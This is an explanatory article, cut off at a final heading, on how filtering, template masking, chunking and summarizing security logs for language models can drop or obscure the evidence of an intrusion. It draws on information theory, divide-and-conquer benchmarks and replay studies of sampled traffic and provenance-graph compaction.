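# How chunking, filtering and summarizing logs for language models loses evidence of intrusions

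## How large logs are cut down before a language model reads them

Computers, network devices and programs keep security logs of what happens on them, such as who logged in, which program started, which file it opened and which other machine it contacted. Security staff search these logs for signs of an intrusion, and some have recently begun using large language models to do part of the reading. The logs are usually far longer than a model can read at once, so software first filters, groups, splits and summarizes them, and the model reads only the result. If this removes the few lines that would have revealed an intrusion, the model can report that nothing happened even if its reasoning is sound.

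An event is one recorded action, usually one line of a log. Most events come from operating systems, security software such as firewalls, and applications such as web servers, according to *Guide to Computer Security Log Management* (Kent and Souppaya, 2006), a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One of its examples is a line from a web server's log that gives the address of the machine that sent a request, the time, the page, a status code and the size of the reply. The request also includes a long argument, partly in numeric codes. When decoded, the argument contains commands to download a file named "nikons" from another machine to the server, mark it as a program and run it. This single line records an attempted break-in, and all the evidence for it is in the argument.

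Kent and Souppaya wrote that network and system administrators traditionally read the logs, often as a low-priority task that many of them found boring. Larger organizations employ security analysts, who work mainly from alerts. Alert triage is the decision whether to dismiss an alert or pass it to a human analyst. Akhtar, Khan and Parkinson point out in *LLM-based event log analysis techniques* (2025) that people who read logs regularly get tired and may overlook important entries, which is one reason for the interest in automating the work.

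An intruder with a stolen password leaves much the same record as the password's owner. The login succeeds, programs run and files open. One login from an unfamiliar address, or one file that the owner had no reason to read, may give the intruder away. A decisive event is one without which an investigator would miss or misunderstand the intrusion, and a log may hold very few of them. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) presents AuditBench, a set of test cases built from real and simulated activity. One case contains a staged example of lateral movement, an intruder's step from one machine to another. Its raw log covers three minutes and has 1,782,760 lines, with a single instance of the attack.

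### Volume and the context window

Language models read text in tokens. A token is about three quarters of an English word, and often less in logs, where addresses, file paths and identifiers break into many small pieces. A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. Anand and colleagues designed their tests for windows of 128,000 tokens, and many models have windows at least that large. They found that 1,000 raw log lines took up 100,000 tokens or more. At about 100 tokens per line, a million lines would fill a hundred context windows of one million tokens each. The three-minute recording alone would fill nearly 180 such windows if its lines are of similar length.

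A model with a window ten times as large would still need ten passes to read the million lines, and every token costs money. Models can also overlook material in long inputs, even when the text fits in the window. Anand and colleagues judged raw Windows logs too large to be practical as input, and ran their raw-log tests only on recordings from Linux.

Suppose a company's log for one day has 1,000,000 lines, and five of them are the decisive evidence of an intrusion. At 03:12 someone logs in to a backup account from an address that has never used it. At 03:20 the account creates a scheduled task, which tells the operating system to run a program at set times and lets the intruder keep access. At 11:40 a process reads a file of stored credentials. At 15:05 the machine connects to a second host, and at 22:30 that host uploads a large archive to an address outside the company. Software keeps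 100,000 of the lines and splits them into 100 pieces of 1,000 lines. A model writes a note on each piece, and a final model call merges the 100 notes into one summary.

| What exists at this point | Amount | Tokens, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| The day's log | 1,000,000 lines | 100,000,000 |
| Lines that pass the filter | 100,000 lines | 10,000,000 |
| One piece, as the model reads it | 1,000 lines | 100,000 |
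| All notes, at 300 tokens each | 100 notes | 30,000 |
| The final summary | 1 text | 1,000 |

The lengths of the notes and the summary are assumptions, but realistic lengths would change little. A 300-token note summarizes 1,000 lines, so it has only 0.3 tokens per line.

Compression also helps by reducing the irrelevant text the model has to read. If all five decisive events pass the filter, they make up five lines in 100,000 instead of five in a million.

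### The steps in order

Systems that analyze logs with language models commonly select evidence before generating text. In *LLM4Log*, Ma, Yang and Chen (2026) reviewed 145 papers from 2020 to 2025 on log analysis with language models. The summarization studies typically followed a pattern the reviewers call "structure-then-generate", in which software arranges the raw lines by time, component, severity or message type and selects the informative ones before a model writes the summary. Most practical designs for other tasks were also layered, using filters, searches or small scoring models to narrow the material before a larger model interpreted it. According to Ma and colleagues, the quality of a summary often depends more on this preparation than on how well the model writes.

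The review is good evidence of how people build these systems, but much weaker evidence on intrusions. Ma and colleagues began their search in software engineering venues, and many of the studies they cover test on a few public collections of logs about system faults. Faults tend to recur in the log, and nobody is trying to hide them. Ma and colleagues list selecting evidence from long, noisy histories as an open problem, because the signals that matter are often sparse.

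The first reduction happens at collection. Machines could record nearly anything they do, but they record only part of it and send that to a SIEM (security information and event management system), the database in which an organization collects and searches its security logs. In *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion*, government agencies advise organizations to weigh how reliable each type of log is, how much it makes visible, how far its collection slows systems down, and what it costs to keep and analyze. These criteria are sensible, but applying them means that some events never reach the database. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, as reported in Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*, warns against letting the version processed on the way into the SIEM become the only lasting copy of an event. Kent and Souppaya likewise suggest that organizations that may need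 logs as evidence keep the original files alongside the centralized and interpreted versions. An organization that keeps the originals can recover what any later step removes, if someone has a reason to go back and look.

A pre-filter then passes on a selection of the collected events. It may be a fixed rule, a database query or a score that ranks events by how unusual they seem. NIST's glossary entry *Event Filtering* describes suppressing log entries because their characteristics make them "unlikely to contain information of interest". The filter thus acts on features of single events, such as their type or severity, often before anyone knows what the investigation will be about. In the running example, it removes nine lines out of ten. A rule that keeps failed logins and discards successful ones would look reasonable on most days but would remove the 03:12 event.

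Parsing turns the surviving lines into templates. A template is the fixed part of a line after software has masked variable values such as names and addresses. Cai, Ryan and Karie (2025), in *LLMLogAnalyzer*, give an example from a Linux log. One line records that a session closed for the user "cyrus", and another that a session closed for the user "test". A parsing program called Drain compares lines word by word, finds that these two share a structure, and assigns both to the template "session closed for user", with a wildcard in place of the name. The names go into a separate list of variables, which Cai and colleagues keep with the template, so their parser destroys nothing. Information is lost when a later step passes on only the template. If the argument in Kent and Souppaya's web server line were treated as a variable, such a step would leave what looks like an ordinary page request.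 Parsing is optional, and Ma and colleagues count a number of systems that give the model raw or lightly cleaned text.

Once software has the templates, it can merge similar entries into one entry with a count, which NIST calls aggregation. If 4,000 sessions closed during the day, the model receives one line and the number 4,000. Their order and times are lost unless the software stores them separately. The running example skips this merging to keep its line counts simple. A provenance graph condenses logs more carefully, by recording which process acted on which file, process or network address. Anand and colleagues convert raw logs into such a graph and write out one line for each connection, in order of time. This reduces their lateral movement case from 1,782,760 lines to 3,189. The new lines are longer, at 250 tokens or more, but the whole recording now comes to between 0.8 and 1 million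 tokens.

Chunking divides the log into chunks, runs of consecutive lines that the model receives in one call. Where events carry a shared identifier, such as a request number, software can sort them by that identifier first; otherwise, Ma and colleagues note, it cuts by time or by count. A cut by count falls after a fixed number of lines, whether or not it separates related events. Sorting by identifier keeps related events together better, but an intruder who changes accounts and machines also changes identifiers. In the running example, if the 100,000 lines are spread evenly over the day, each 1,000-line chunk covers a little over 14 minutes. The login and the scheduled task both land in chunk 14, the credential read in chunk 49, the connection in chunk 63 and the upload in chunk 94, so no call contains more than two of the five events.

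In the map step, the model processes each chunk separately, along with its instructions, and writes a note on it. The instructions can require a strict format. For example, Anand and colleagues ask for the times of suspicious activity, the key log lines and an explanation, so that a reader can trace a claim back to the log. Free-form notes are easier to read but harder to check. With either format, the model selects what to report from chunk 49 without access to the contents of chunk 14.

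The reduce step merges the notes into one answer. Anand and colleagues use a fixed rule for this. They join the outputs of all chunks into one list, and in alert triage they count an attack as found if the model flags any chunk. This rule keeps every finding in the notes, but it also keeps every false alarm, and it cannot connect two harmless-looking notes that describe the same intruder. A further model call could connect them because it reads all 100 notes together, but it can also leave out evidence that the notes had kept.

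### Rolling summaries and search on demand

Some systems replace the separate notes with a rolling summary, which the model rewrites at each chunk. Akhtar and colleagues describe an anomaly detector of this general kind, whose prompts give the model a summary of its own earlier responses. A rolling summary gives the model context from earlier chunks. When it reaches the credential read in chunk 49, the summary may still mention the odd login from chunk 14, so the model can connect the two immediately. But by then the model has rewritten the summary 34 times since the login, and by the end of the day it will have done so 86 times. Each time, it may drop the login to make room for details from the newest chunk.

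Retrieval keeps the log whole and fetches only the pieces needed to answer a question. In the system of Cai and colleagues, a model first classifies the user's question as needing all the parsed events, part of the log, or no log data. If part of the log is enough, the model chooses among a keyword search, a template search, and a semantic search, which compares the question with stored chunks by meaning and returns the two closest. Cai and colleagues chose this design partly because they consider map-and-reduce summaries and step-by-step refinement slow and expensive.

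Their chunks are small, typically 1,024 tokens, or about ten lines at 100 tokens a line. The day's log in the running example would make nearly 98,000 chunks, and one semantic search would give the model about twenty of the million lines. That may be enough if a user, or a model that can issue its own queries, takes the name of the backup account from one result and searches for it, since the remaining lines can still be retrieved. But the model won't see an event that no query matches, and a vague question such as "did anything suspicious happen yesterday?" gives a search little to match.

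### Four kinds of loss

The most obvious loss is a dropped event. Administrators at the company create dozens of scheduled tasks a day, so the pre-filter treats task creation as routine and drops the 03:20 event. Later steps cannot restore it from the input they receive.

Masking can also keep an event but hide its telling detail. The 03:12 login is correctly counted as one of several thousand successful logins under a single template, but a mask has replaced its unfamiliar address, which was the only odd thing about it.

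Cutting the link between events loses evidence even when each event keeps all its details. The note on chunk 14 mentions the backup account, the note on chunk 49 mentions only the process that read the credential file, and neither shows that the same intruder was behind both. Sometimes the link is already missing from the original logs. Kent and Souppaya describe one source that records an address but no username and another that records a username but no address, so the two have no common value to join them by. They also warn that inaccurate clocks can make timestamps place one event 45 seconds before another when it really happened two minutes after, and an investigator would then mistake the effect for the cause.

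Finally, a summary can include a decisive event but make it seem unimportant. The note on chunk 94 describes the 22:30 upload as "large outbound transfer, probably backup", which is defensible because the account is a backup account. A reduce step that ranks the notes by urgency will put this one near the bottom or omit it. If it is omitted, the upload that the map step played down is missing from the final text.

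Stage recall is the share of decisive events entering a step that remain in its output. If three of the five pass the pre-filter, its stage recall is 60 percent. This measure reliably reflects dropped events, but it can be 100 percent even when a summary lists a login without its address, a file read without its account and an upload with an innocent explanation. To catch those losses, an evaluator has to check whether the output still gives the detail that made each remaining event suspicious, ties the event to the others, and presents it as something to investigate.

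## What theory says each step can lose

Each step after collection works only from what the previous step passed on. This limits what the last model can know, however well it reasons, and information theory gives the limit an exact form called the data processing inequality. Let X stand for the truth about the intrusion (whether one took place, and which accounts and machines it involved), Y for the stored log, and Z for any text that software produces from the log. The entropy H(X) measures uncertainty about X in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has read Y. The difference is the mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), which measures how much Y reveals about X. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, proves that if Z depends on X only through Y, then

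I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

Anyone who has the log can produce the summary from it, so the summary adds no information about X to the log. Replacing the log with the summary therefore cannot lower the uncertainty about X. The argument also covers language models, whose output varies from run to run, because that variation is unrelated to the intrusion.

The inequality also applies at every later step, so once the pre-filter has removed every trace of the 03:20 scheduled task, a better model at the last step cannot recover it. The model might guess that an intruder with a stolen account set up a way to return, but that guess would come from general knowledge about intruders.

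*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) applies the inequality to summaries that one model call sends to another. It derives that the lowest error rate achievable from a summary is never below the lowest achievable from the full text, because a reader of the full text could always write the summary first and answer from that. Fano's inequality, which Tulsiani also proves, converts remaining uncertainty into a minimum error rate. For example, if an intruder entered through one of 16 equally likely accounts and the summary contains nothing that favors any of them, four bits of uncertainty remain. No method of naming the account can then do better than a blind guess, which is wrong 15 times in 16.

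These limits bind only a reader who has nothing but the summary. Chodrow (2017), in *Divergence, Entropy, Information*, states the data processing inequality with the proviso "in the absence of additional information sources", and the original log is such a source. If Q is the result of a search in the log, the reader's information becomes

I(X;(Z,Q)) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Q|Z),

where the last term is what the search adds to the summary. It is never negative, and it can be large. A search for the backup account could bring back the 03:20 event after every later step had lost it. But something has to prompt the search, so a path back to the raw log helps most when the summary keeps at least one clue. When no clue survives, the prompt has to come from outside the summary, for example from a customer's complaint or a routine check of sampled dropped lines.

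### Compression that loses nothing, and compression that helps

Some compression loses nothing relevant. An output that preserves all the information about the quantity of interest is called a sufficient statistic. In one of Tulsiani's exercises, a coin with one of two possible biases is tossed repeatedly. The number of heads contains all the information the tosses give about the bias, so their order doesn't matter. Similarly, replacing 4,000 failed logins with one line and a count is harmless if the only question is whether someone is guessing passwords at a high rate. But it loses needed evidence if the question is whether the guesses came from the same address as the 03:12 login. Whether a step loses anything important depends on the question, and software usually has to compress the log before anyone has asked one.

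Mutual information also assumes a reader who can extract anything a text contains, however much computation that takes. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, drop this assumption. They fix the set of prediction methods that a reader can use, and define usable information as the amount by which the text reduces the expected loss of the best method in that set. Under this definition, processing can add information. For example, a person can predict much more from a decrypted message than from the encrypted one, even though the encrypted message may completely determine the plain text. Similarly, decoding the numeric codes in the argument of the web server line described earlier makes the download commands legible to a model that might have overlooked them. But if a text is statistically independent of the intrusion, its usable information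 about the intrusion is still zero for every reader, so processing cannot recover evidence that the text no longer contains.

Shortening a log can make it more usable if a model's accuracy falls as its input grows. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, note that proofs in favor of a single reader with all the text assume that this does not happen. In their model, a chain of calls with fresh context windows loses accuracy whenever one call hands a summary to the next, but avoids the errors that a crowded window causes. The single reader always does at least as well if length has no effect on accuracy, but the chain can do better if accuracy falls with length. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) therefore calls the data processing inequality "a foundational starting point, not a method-selection theorem". For logs,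 the inequality proves that a dropped event is unavailable to later steps, but not that a model would have noticed the event among a million lines.

### Masked values and rare templates

Masking can leave the 03:12 login almost identical to a routine one. Suppose one line records a successful login to the backup account from 10.0.4.12, the machine that normally uses it, and another records one from 203.0.113.77, which has never used it. Once software masks the addresses, the lines differ only in their times. Unless the time is itself suspicious, every later step is as likely to flag the routine login as the malicious one, and changing the threshold or using a stronger model can't fix that.

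Software could avoid this loss by checking the address against the account's history before masking it, then writing "new for this account" in its place. This takes a few tokens and keeps the fact that matters. However, the designer still has to anticipate which facts will matter. For example, a label for unfamiliar addresses doesn't preserve evidence of commands hidden in the argument of a web request.

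Keeping only the k most common templates necessarily discards rare events. Suppose the 100,000 lines that pass the filter fall into 500 templates, and each template's count is inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth is a tenth as common as the first. The top 100 templates then cover 76 percent of the lines, and the hundredth has about 147 occurrences. Keeping only those 100 drops every rarer template, including the one for the creation of scheduled tasks, which happens a few dozen times a day. The result looks thorough because it covers about three quarters of the lines, but it contains no events from the rare templates for any model to detect.

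Putting the rarest templates at the top would keep such events but fill the list with harmless oddities, like one-off software errors. It would also put the 03:12 login near the bottom, because successful logins share one of the most common templates in the log. Ranking templates by count therefore cannot single out the login in either order.

### How often evidence survives

Suppose the pre-filter keeps 95 percent of decisive events, the map step keeps 90 percent of those that reach it, and the reduce step keeps 90 percent of those in the map step's notes. A decisive event then reaches the final summary with probability 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90, or about 0.77, so nearly a quarter of the events are lost even though no step loses more than one in ten. This calculation doesn't assume that the steps are independent, because each step's recall is measured only on the events that reached it. However,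 all three recalls must be measured on the same intrusions.

A stronger model in the last step cannot make up for the earlier losses, and some experimental evidence supports spending money on the earlier steps. He, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, had one model summarize long texts and another answer questions from the summaries. On patient records, replacing a summarizing model of 1 billion parameters with one of 7 billion raised accuracy by 60 percent, while enlarging the answering model from 70 billion to 405 billion raised it by only 12 percent. The summarizing models also made errors that stage recall would not count. Of the faulty summaries, 36.3 percent had a wrong answer, 33.3 percent had no answer, and 30.4 percent lacked necessary details. In a log summary, a note that gives the wrong account for the 03:12 login would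 count as having kept the event, but it would misdirect the investigator.

For an intrusion with five decisive events, the outcome also depends on whether the losses occur together. If each event has a 0.23 chance of being lost, independently of the others, all five are lost in about one case in 1,500, and all five survive in only 27 percent of cases. The same software can therefore be good at noticing intrusions and bad at reconstructing them. Noticing an intrusion this reliably also requires that any single event be enough to raise the alarm, which is doubtful for an upload that looks like a backup. If an analyst needs at least three of the five events, the chance that enough survive is 92 percent.

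The five events are unlikely to be lost independently, because the same intruder caused them all. A rule that excludes the backup account as a noisy source could remove most of them at once. Anchan and Sen use a simple model of shared failure for parallel model calls, which can be applied to log events by analogy. In some share of cases, one random draw decides whether all five events survive, and in the rest each event has its own draw. In the table, the average survival rate stays at 77 percent and only this share changes.

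| Decisive events that survive | No losses shared | Shared in half of cases | Always shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 99.9% | 88% | 77% |
| At least three | 92% | 84% | 77% |
| All five | 27% | 52% | 77% |

If an intrusion's events are always lost together, the company misses 23 percent of intrusions entirely, instead of one in 1,500. Reconstruction improves, because an intrusion that leaves any evidence leaves all of it. A reported recall of 77 percent is consistent with every column of the table, so a company cannot tell from recall which situation it is in. Measuring the correlation between pairs of events would not be enough either, since Anchan and Sen show that the chance of joint failure can differ even when the pairwise correlation is the same. An evaluator has to count the intrusions that lost all their evidence.

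A rolling summary adds many more opportunities for loss. If each rewrite keeps a given detail with probability 0.99, the 03:12 login, which has to survive 86 rewrites after its own chunk, has only a 42 percent chance of remaining in the summary at the end of the day. The 22:30 upload has to survive just six rewrites and has a 94 percent chance. A constant rate is a simplification, since a model that has kept a striking detail through ten rewrites will probably keep it through the next. Still, a rolling summary tends to lose more from the beginning of an intrusion than from the end, and the beginning is often what investigators most need to find.

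*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) separates the loss caused by repeated rewriting from other losses, in an experiment on tasks unrelated to logs. Each agent left the next a 300-character note. An agent given the complete record did about as well as the agent that had gathered the experience, so the change of agent did not itself cause the loss. In the cases with the largest losses, writing each note from only the previous note and the newest experience, instead of the full record, accounted for 70 and 82 percent of the loss with two models and 40 percent with a weaker one. Software that keeps the raw log could avoid much of this loss by rereading the log at each rewrite, though the log would have to fit in the context window.

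### Boundaries between chunks

Chunking drops no lines, but it can separate lines that make sense only together. A sequence that spans w consecutive lines has w − 1 gaps between neighboring lines. With chunks of c lines, a boundary falls in one gap out of every c. If the sequence is no longer than a chunk and starts at a random place, the chance that a boundary cuts it is therefore

(w − 1)/c.

A sequence of 51 lines has a 50/1,000, or 5 percent, chance of being cut when the log is split into chunks of 1,000 lines. At the example's rate of about 69 filtered lines a minute, the 03:20 scheduled task comes about 556 lines after the 03:12 login, so the chance of a cut between them is 56 percent. Both events happen to fall in chunk 14, which ends less than two minutes after the task.

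Overlapping the chunks can keep nearby events together. If neighboring 1,000-line chunks share 50 lines, every sequence of up to 51 lines appears whole in at least one of them, and the model reads only about 5 percent more text. Guaranteeing that the login and the scheduled task appear in the same chunk would require an overlap of about 556 lines, which would more than double the text the model reads. Overlap cannot put events that are hours apart in the same chunk. The credential read at 11:40, for example, comes about 35,000 lines after the login. The notes or a rolling summary must preserve the link between those events, or someone must recover it by searching the log.

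### Merging the notes

If the reduce step keeps every flagged item, false alarms add up quickly. With 100 chunks a day and a 5 percent chance of a false flag in each, analysts receive about five false reports a day. If the false flags are independent, the chance of at least one on a day without an intrusion is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4 percent, so a rule that declares an intrusion whenever any chunk is flagged would declare one almost every day. To limit false declarations to one in 20 days without an intrusion, the false-flag rate per chunk would have to fall to about one in 2,000. At the 5 percent rate, if a real intrusion with evidence in four chunks occurs once in 1,000 days, analysts will receive nearly 5,000 false reports for at most four true ones.

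A model that condenses the notes can remove most of these false reports. It may also remove true ones, because it has only the short descriptions in the notes, not the log lines they describe. Suppose it drops 80 percent of the false reports and 10 percent of the true ones. Analysts then receive one false report a day instead of five, but recall for this step is the 0.90 assumed above. This may well be worthwhile if they have no time to investigate five, because they might otherwise leave true reports unread.

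Both kinds of merging fail if the map step has already reduced its evidence to a verdict. In an artificial example, one chunk shows whether an employee's badge opened the office door that morning, and another shows whether the employee's account logged in from the office or from elsewhere. A mismatch means somebody else is using the account, and all four combinations are equally common. Either record alone leaves the chance of misuse at 50 percent, but together they show whether the account is being misused. Tulsiani's notes contain an example with the same structure, using two independent bits and a third that records whether they differ.

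*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) examines this problem for agents that report only a probability to a final decision-maker. To exclude ordinary mistakes, it assumes that each probability is exactly right given the evidence its sender has. The loss is the difference between the best prediction from the reports and the best prediction from the underlying evidence, and it can be greater than zero even with perfect reports. In the badge example, the agents reading the two chunks would each correctly report 50 percent, and merging their reports would lose the whole bit of information. Notes that listed the badge record and the login location would lose nothing. To preserve evidence of intrusions that show up only when chunks are combined, notes therefore have to include accounts, addresses and times that look harmless on their own.

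### Dividing the error into three parts

Longer chunks reduce cuts and produce fewer notes to merge, but they also give the model more text to get confused by. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, a different group from the one that defined usable information, developed a framework for this trade-off. They give the system's answer a score between 0 and 1, divide it by the score of an ideal answer, and write the result as a product:

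overall fidelity = task fidelity × aggregator fidelity × model fidelity.

Task fidelity is the best score any allowed merging method could reach from the best possible notes, as a fraction of the ideal answer's score. It falls when the answer depends on connections between chunks that the notes cannot express. Aggregator fidelity is the actual merging method's score from those ideal notes, as a fraction of the best method's score. Model fidelity is the score from the notes the model actually wrote, as a fraction of the score from ideal notes. It includes the model's confusion, which grows with chunk length. The three fidelities multiply, so values of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.75 give 54 percent of the ideal score. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum of three losses.

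The equation is true by definition because the intermediate scores cancel. It is useful because the three losses need different remedies. A better model for reading chunks doesn't improve task fidelity, which depends on what the notes are allowed to contain. One of Xu and colleagues' examples is finding the second smallest number in a long list. Keeping only the second smallest number from each chunk may lose the answer, but keeping the two smallest always preserves it. Similarly, in the running example, chunk 14 contains both the login and the scheduled task, so a format that allows only the most suspicious event per chunk will lose at least one of them.

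Xu and colleagues distinguish tasks by which loss is largest. When Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had to find one value in 128,000 tokens of random pairs, the main problem was length. Its accuracy was 0.15 on the whole text and 0.99 with chunks of 1,000 tokens. Identifying a masked character in a long dialogue depended on connections across the text, and the same chunking lowered accuracy from 0.18 to 0.04. Looking for one telltale log line resembles the retrieval task, while reconstructing an intrusion that lasted all day is closer to the dialogue task. In *Lost in Decomposition*, Guo, Su and colleagues also found that methods for handling long texts in several steps do not work on every kind of dataset.

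Overlap between chunks did little to improve these results. When Xu and colleagues let neighboring chunks of 16,000 tokens share 1,000 tokens, the Llama model's score on one set of questions fell from 0.63 to 0.54, and its summarization score rose from 0.24 to 0.25. The tests used ordinary text, so they give little guidance on chunk sizes for security logs. Later benchmarks test chunk sizes on those logs directly.

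The framework also includes a proof that, beyond some length, weaker models working on chunks outperform a stronger model reading everything at once. The proof assumes that the stronger model's logarithmic loss grows faster than in proportion to length, while the loss per chunk, including loss from merging, stays below a fixed bound. The measurements only partly support the assumption about the stronger model. When asked for the number of a given rank in a list, GPT-4o, the strongest model tested, scored 0.54 at 64,000 tokens and 0.33 at 128,000, so its loss less than doubled, from 0.62 to 1.11. On the retrieval task, it made no errors at any length. The loss of the smaller GPT-4o mini did more than double between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens on the ranking task. All the models in these main tests date from 2024, so the length at which splitting would start to help a current model is uncertain.

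Anchan and Sen estimate the crossing point from measurements for chains of calls, which resemble a rolling summary. If the loss at each step rises in proportion to the length of the context, their model gives a best number of steps per call of

√(2h/a),

where h is the loss at each handoff and a is the extra loss per step that comes from one more step's worth of text. If handoffs lose twice as much, the best chunk is about 40 percent longer. They tested their broader model on a task of reconciling financial transactions, and it predicted that splitting would start to win at about 10 steps. Splitting did win at 20, 50 and 100 steps, with success rates within 9 percentage points of the predictions. The test covered one task and one model, and no runs shorter than 20 steps, so it did not check the predicted crossing itself.

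Splitting may perform badly even if it beats a single pass. A fixed loss per chunk compounds, so a system that loses 1 percent of its fidelity at each of 100 chunks retains only about 37 percent. An intrusion spread over a day may also violate the assumption of a fixed bound, because each additional chunk can separate more of the intrusion's events.

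## Replay studies of sampled and compressed logs

The survival rates in the calculations above were assumptions. For older ways of shrinking logs, researchers have measured survival rates by replaying a full recording and a reduced copy through the same detector or search and comparing the results. The main studies date from 2006 to 2020, before language models were used to read logs, so they don't measure how well a model works with a reduced log. But they are the most exact measurements available of what a reduction removes.

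### Sampled network traffic

Fast network links carry more packets than routers can easily record, so operators often record only a sample. In *Is Sampled Data Sufficient for Anomaly Detection?*, Mai, Chuah and colleagues (2006) tested how sampling affects attack detection, using recordings from the backbone of a large internet provider. They compared four sampling methods. Random packet sampling keeps each packet with the same probability, such as 1 in 100. Random flow sampling keeps or drops whole flows, where a flow is all the packets in one connection. Smart sampling and sample-and-hold favor large flows because they were designed to measure which connections carry the most traffic. At each sampling level, Mai and colleagues set all four methods to keep about the same share of flows.

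One detector flagged sudden surges in the number of new flows, which can indicate an attempt to overwhelm a service with traffic. It flagged 21 in the full 17-hour recording. The table shows how many it flagged in the samples.

| Sampling level | Share of flows kept | Random flow | Random packet | Sample-and-hold | Smart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 36.7% | 21 | 19 | 18 | 18 |
| 1 in 100 | 8.03% | 18 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
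| 1 in 1,000 | 1.47% | 13 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Mai and colleagues did not establish what caused the surges, and some may have been harmless. The table therefore measures agreement with the full recording, not the number of missed attacks.

Most of the surges consisted of many small flows, which smart sampling and sample-and-hold tend to drop. In another recording, at the 1-in-100 level, smart sampling kept 62.7 percent of all packets but preserved fewer surges than packet sampling, which kept 1 percent. The share of data kept does not reliably indicate how much evidence is kept, as was also true of the most common templates in the running example.

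Random flow sampling has no preference for large flows, but it still lost eight surges at the highest level. If software keeps each flow with probability p, the variance of the number of new flows per unit of time is approximately

p²σ² + λp(1 − p),

where σ² is the variance in the full recording and λ is the average number of new flows per unit of time. The second term is noise from the sampling itself. At 1 in 1,000 it made up almost 80 percent of the total. The detector compares the variance in a short window with the variance of the whole recording, so the added noise makes a real surge stand out less.

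Sampling also created misleading evidence. In a port scan, someone tries many addresses or ports to find a service that responds. One scan detector treats a flow with a single opening packet as a failed connection and flags sources with many failures. On a full one-hour recording, it found 79.6 percent of the scanners on a list researchers had compiled by hand. When packet sampling kept 1 packet in 10, the detector found about 81 percent, but false alarms tripled because sampling had cut many ordinary connections down to one packet, so they looked like failed attempts. At 1 in 500, it found only 45.6 percent of the scanners. Similarly, a pre-filter that keeps failed logins and drops successful ones could make an employee who mistyped a password look like someone who never got in.

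Random flow sampling avoided most of these false alarms, and at a rate of 1 in 500 it reduced the number of scanners found by only about 15 percent compared with the full recording. But the router has to look up the flow of every packet, which Mai and colleagues considered too demanding. *Influence of Data-Reduction Techniques on Traffic Anomaly Detection* (2007) examined a week of data from two other backbones and also described detectors of unusual traffic as extremely sensitive to the method of reduction.

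### Compression that keeps causal paths

Investigators use system logs to trace how an intrusion spread. A backward trace starts from a suspicious event in a provenance graph and follows the flow of data back in time to find how the intruder got in. A forward trace finds everything the intruder could have affected. Random sampling works badly for tracing because one missing or false link can change everything the trace reaches after it. *High Fidelity Data Reduction for Big Data Security Dependency Analyses* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2016, a different group from the two Xu groups already discussed) estimates that a single false link could easily lead to hundreds of false results a few steps later. The paper presents causality-preserved reduction, a method that merges events without changing the traces.

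Suppose the process that reads the credential file in the running example reads it in pieces and copies them into an archive. The graph has two links:

credential file → process → archive

This graph is drawn from a log of five events. The right-hand columns show how causality-preserved reduction and a later method, full dependence preservation, handle those events.

| Time | Event | Causality-preserved reduction | Full dependence preservation |
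|---|---|---|---|
| 11:40:01 | Process reads credential file | Keeps | Keeps |
| 11:40:02 | Process reads credential file | Merges with 11:40:01 | Merges with 11:40:01 |
| 11:40:03 | Process writes to archive | Keeps | Keeps |
| 11:40:04 | Process reads credential file | Keeps | Merges with 11:40:01 |
| 11:40:05 | Process writes to archive | Keeps | Merges with 11:40:03 |

Causality-preserved reduction merges two events of the same type between the same two objects if no data flowed into the source or out of the destination between them. The reads at 11:40:01 and 11:40:02 can therefore be merged. The read at 11:40:04 stays separate because the process wrote to the archive after the earlier reads. The two writes also stay separate because the process read the file again between them. A merged event keeps the start time of the first event and the end time of the last.

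Xu and colleagues tested the method on a month of logs from 31 machines in a corporate research laboratory, containing more than 10 billion events. It removed 56 percent of the data. Xu and colleagues added an optional step for processes with more than 20 events in five seconds, because some programs produce bursts of interleaved reads and writes that the method cannot merge. The step treats each burst as a unit, which preserves the links into and out of the burst but can introduce false links inside it. The step raised the reduction to 70 percent, and dropping events on temporary files and certain system files raised it to 77 percent. The optional step had a false positive rate of 0.2 percent, compared with 13.9 percent for a simpler method that merged events within fixed time windows without checking what happened between them.

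Hossain, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Dependence-Preserving Data Compaction for Scalable Forensic Analysis*, achieved larger reductions by considering the whole graph. In the example, the credential file did not change between the reads, so the later reads cannot connect the process to any new source of data. Full dependence preservation therefore merges the three reads into one and the two writes into one. If a new process had written to the credential file between the second and third reads, the method would have kept the third read because it could have carried data from that process.

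Hossain and colleagues prove that full dependence preservation does not change the result of a backward trace from any object at any time. Forward traces also give the same results, provided they start just after the starting object acquires a new source of data. Hossain and colleagues argue that a file or process can become compromised only at these moments.

A more aggressive version, source dependence preservation, protects only links to objects with no recorded origin, such as network connections and files that existed before the recording began. Suppose three processes each read the credential file and then write to the archive, and none has any other input. This version keeps all three reads but only the first write. An investigator can still trace the archive back to the credential file, but the graph no longer shows that the other two processes wrote to it.

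Full dependence preservation and source dependence preservation both merge only reads, writes and loads, which typically make up over 95 percent of events. They leave program starts, deletions, renames and permission changes unchanged. On five sets of logs from servers and desktop machines, the full version reduced the number of events by a factor of 7 on average, and the source version by a factor of 9.2. Hossain and colleagues reimplemented causality-preserved reduction, which achieved a factor of 1.8 on the same logs. They report that files on disk became 35 and 41 times smaller, respectively, with the full and source versions, but a more compact file format accounts for a factor of about 8 in both figures.

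### Measuring what remains

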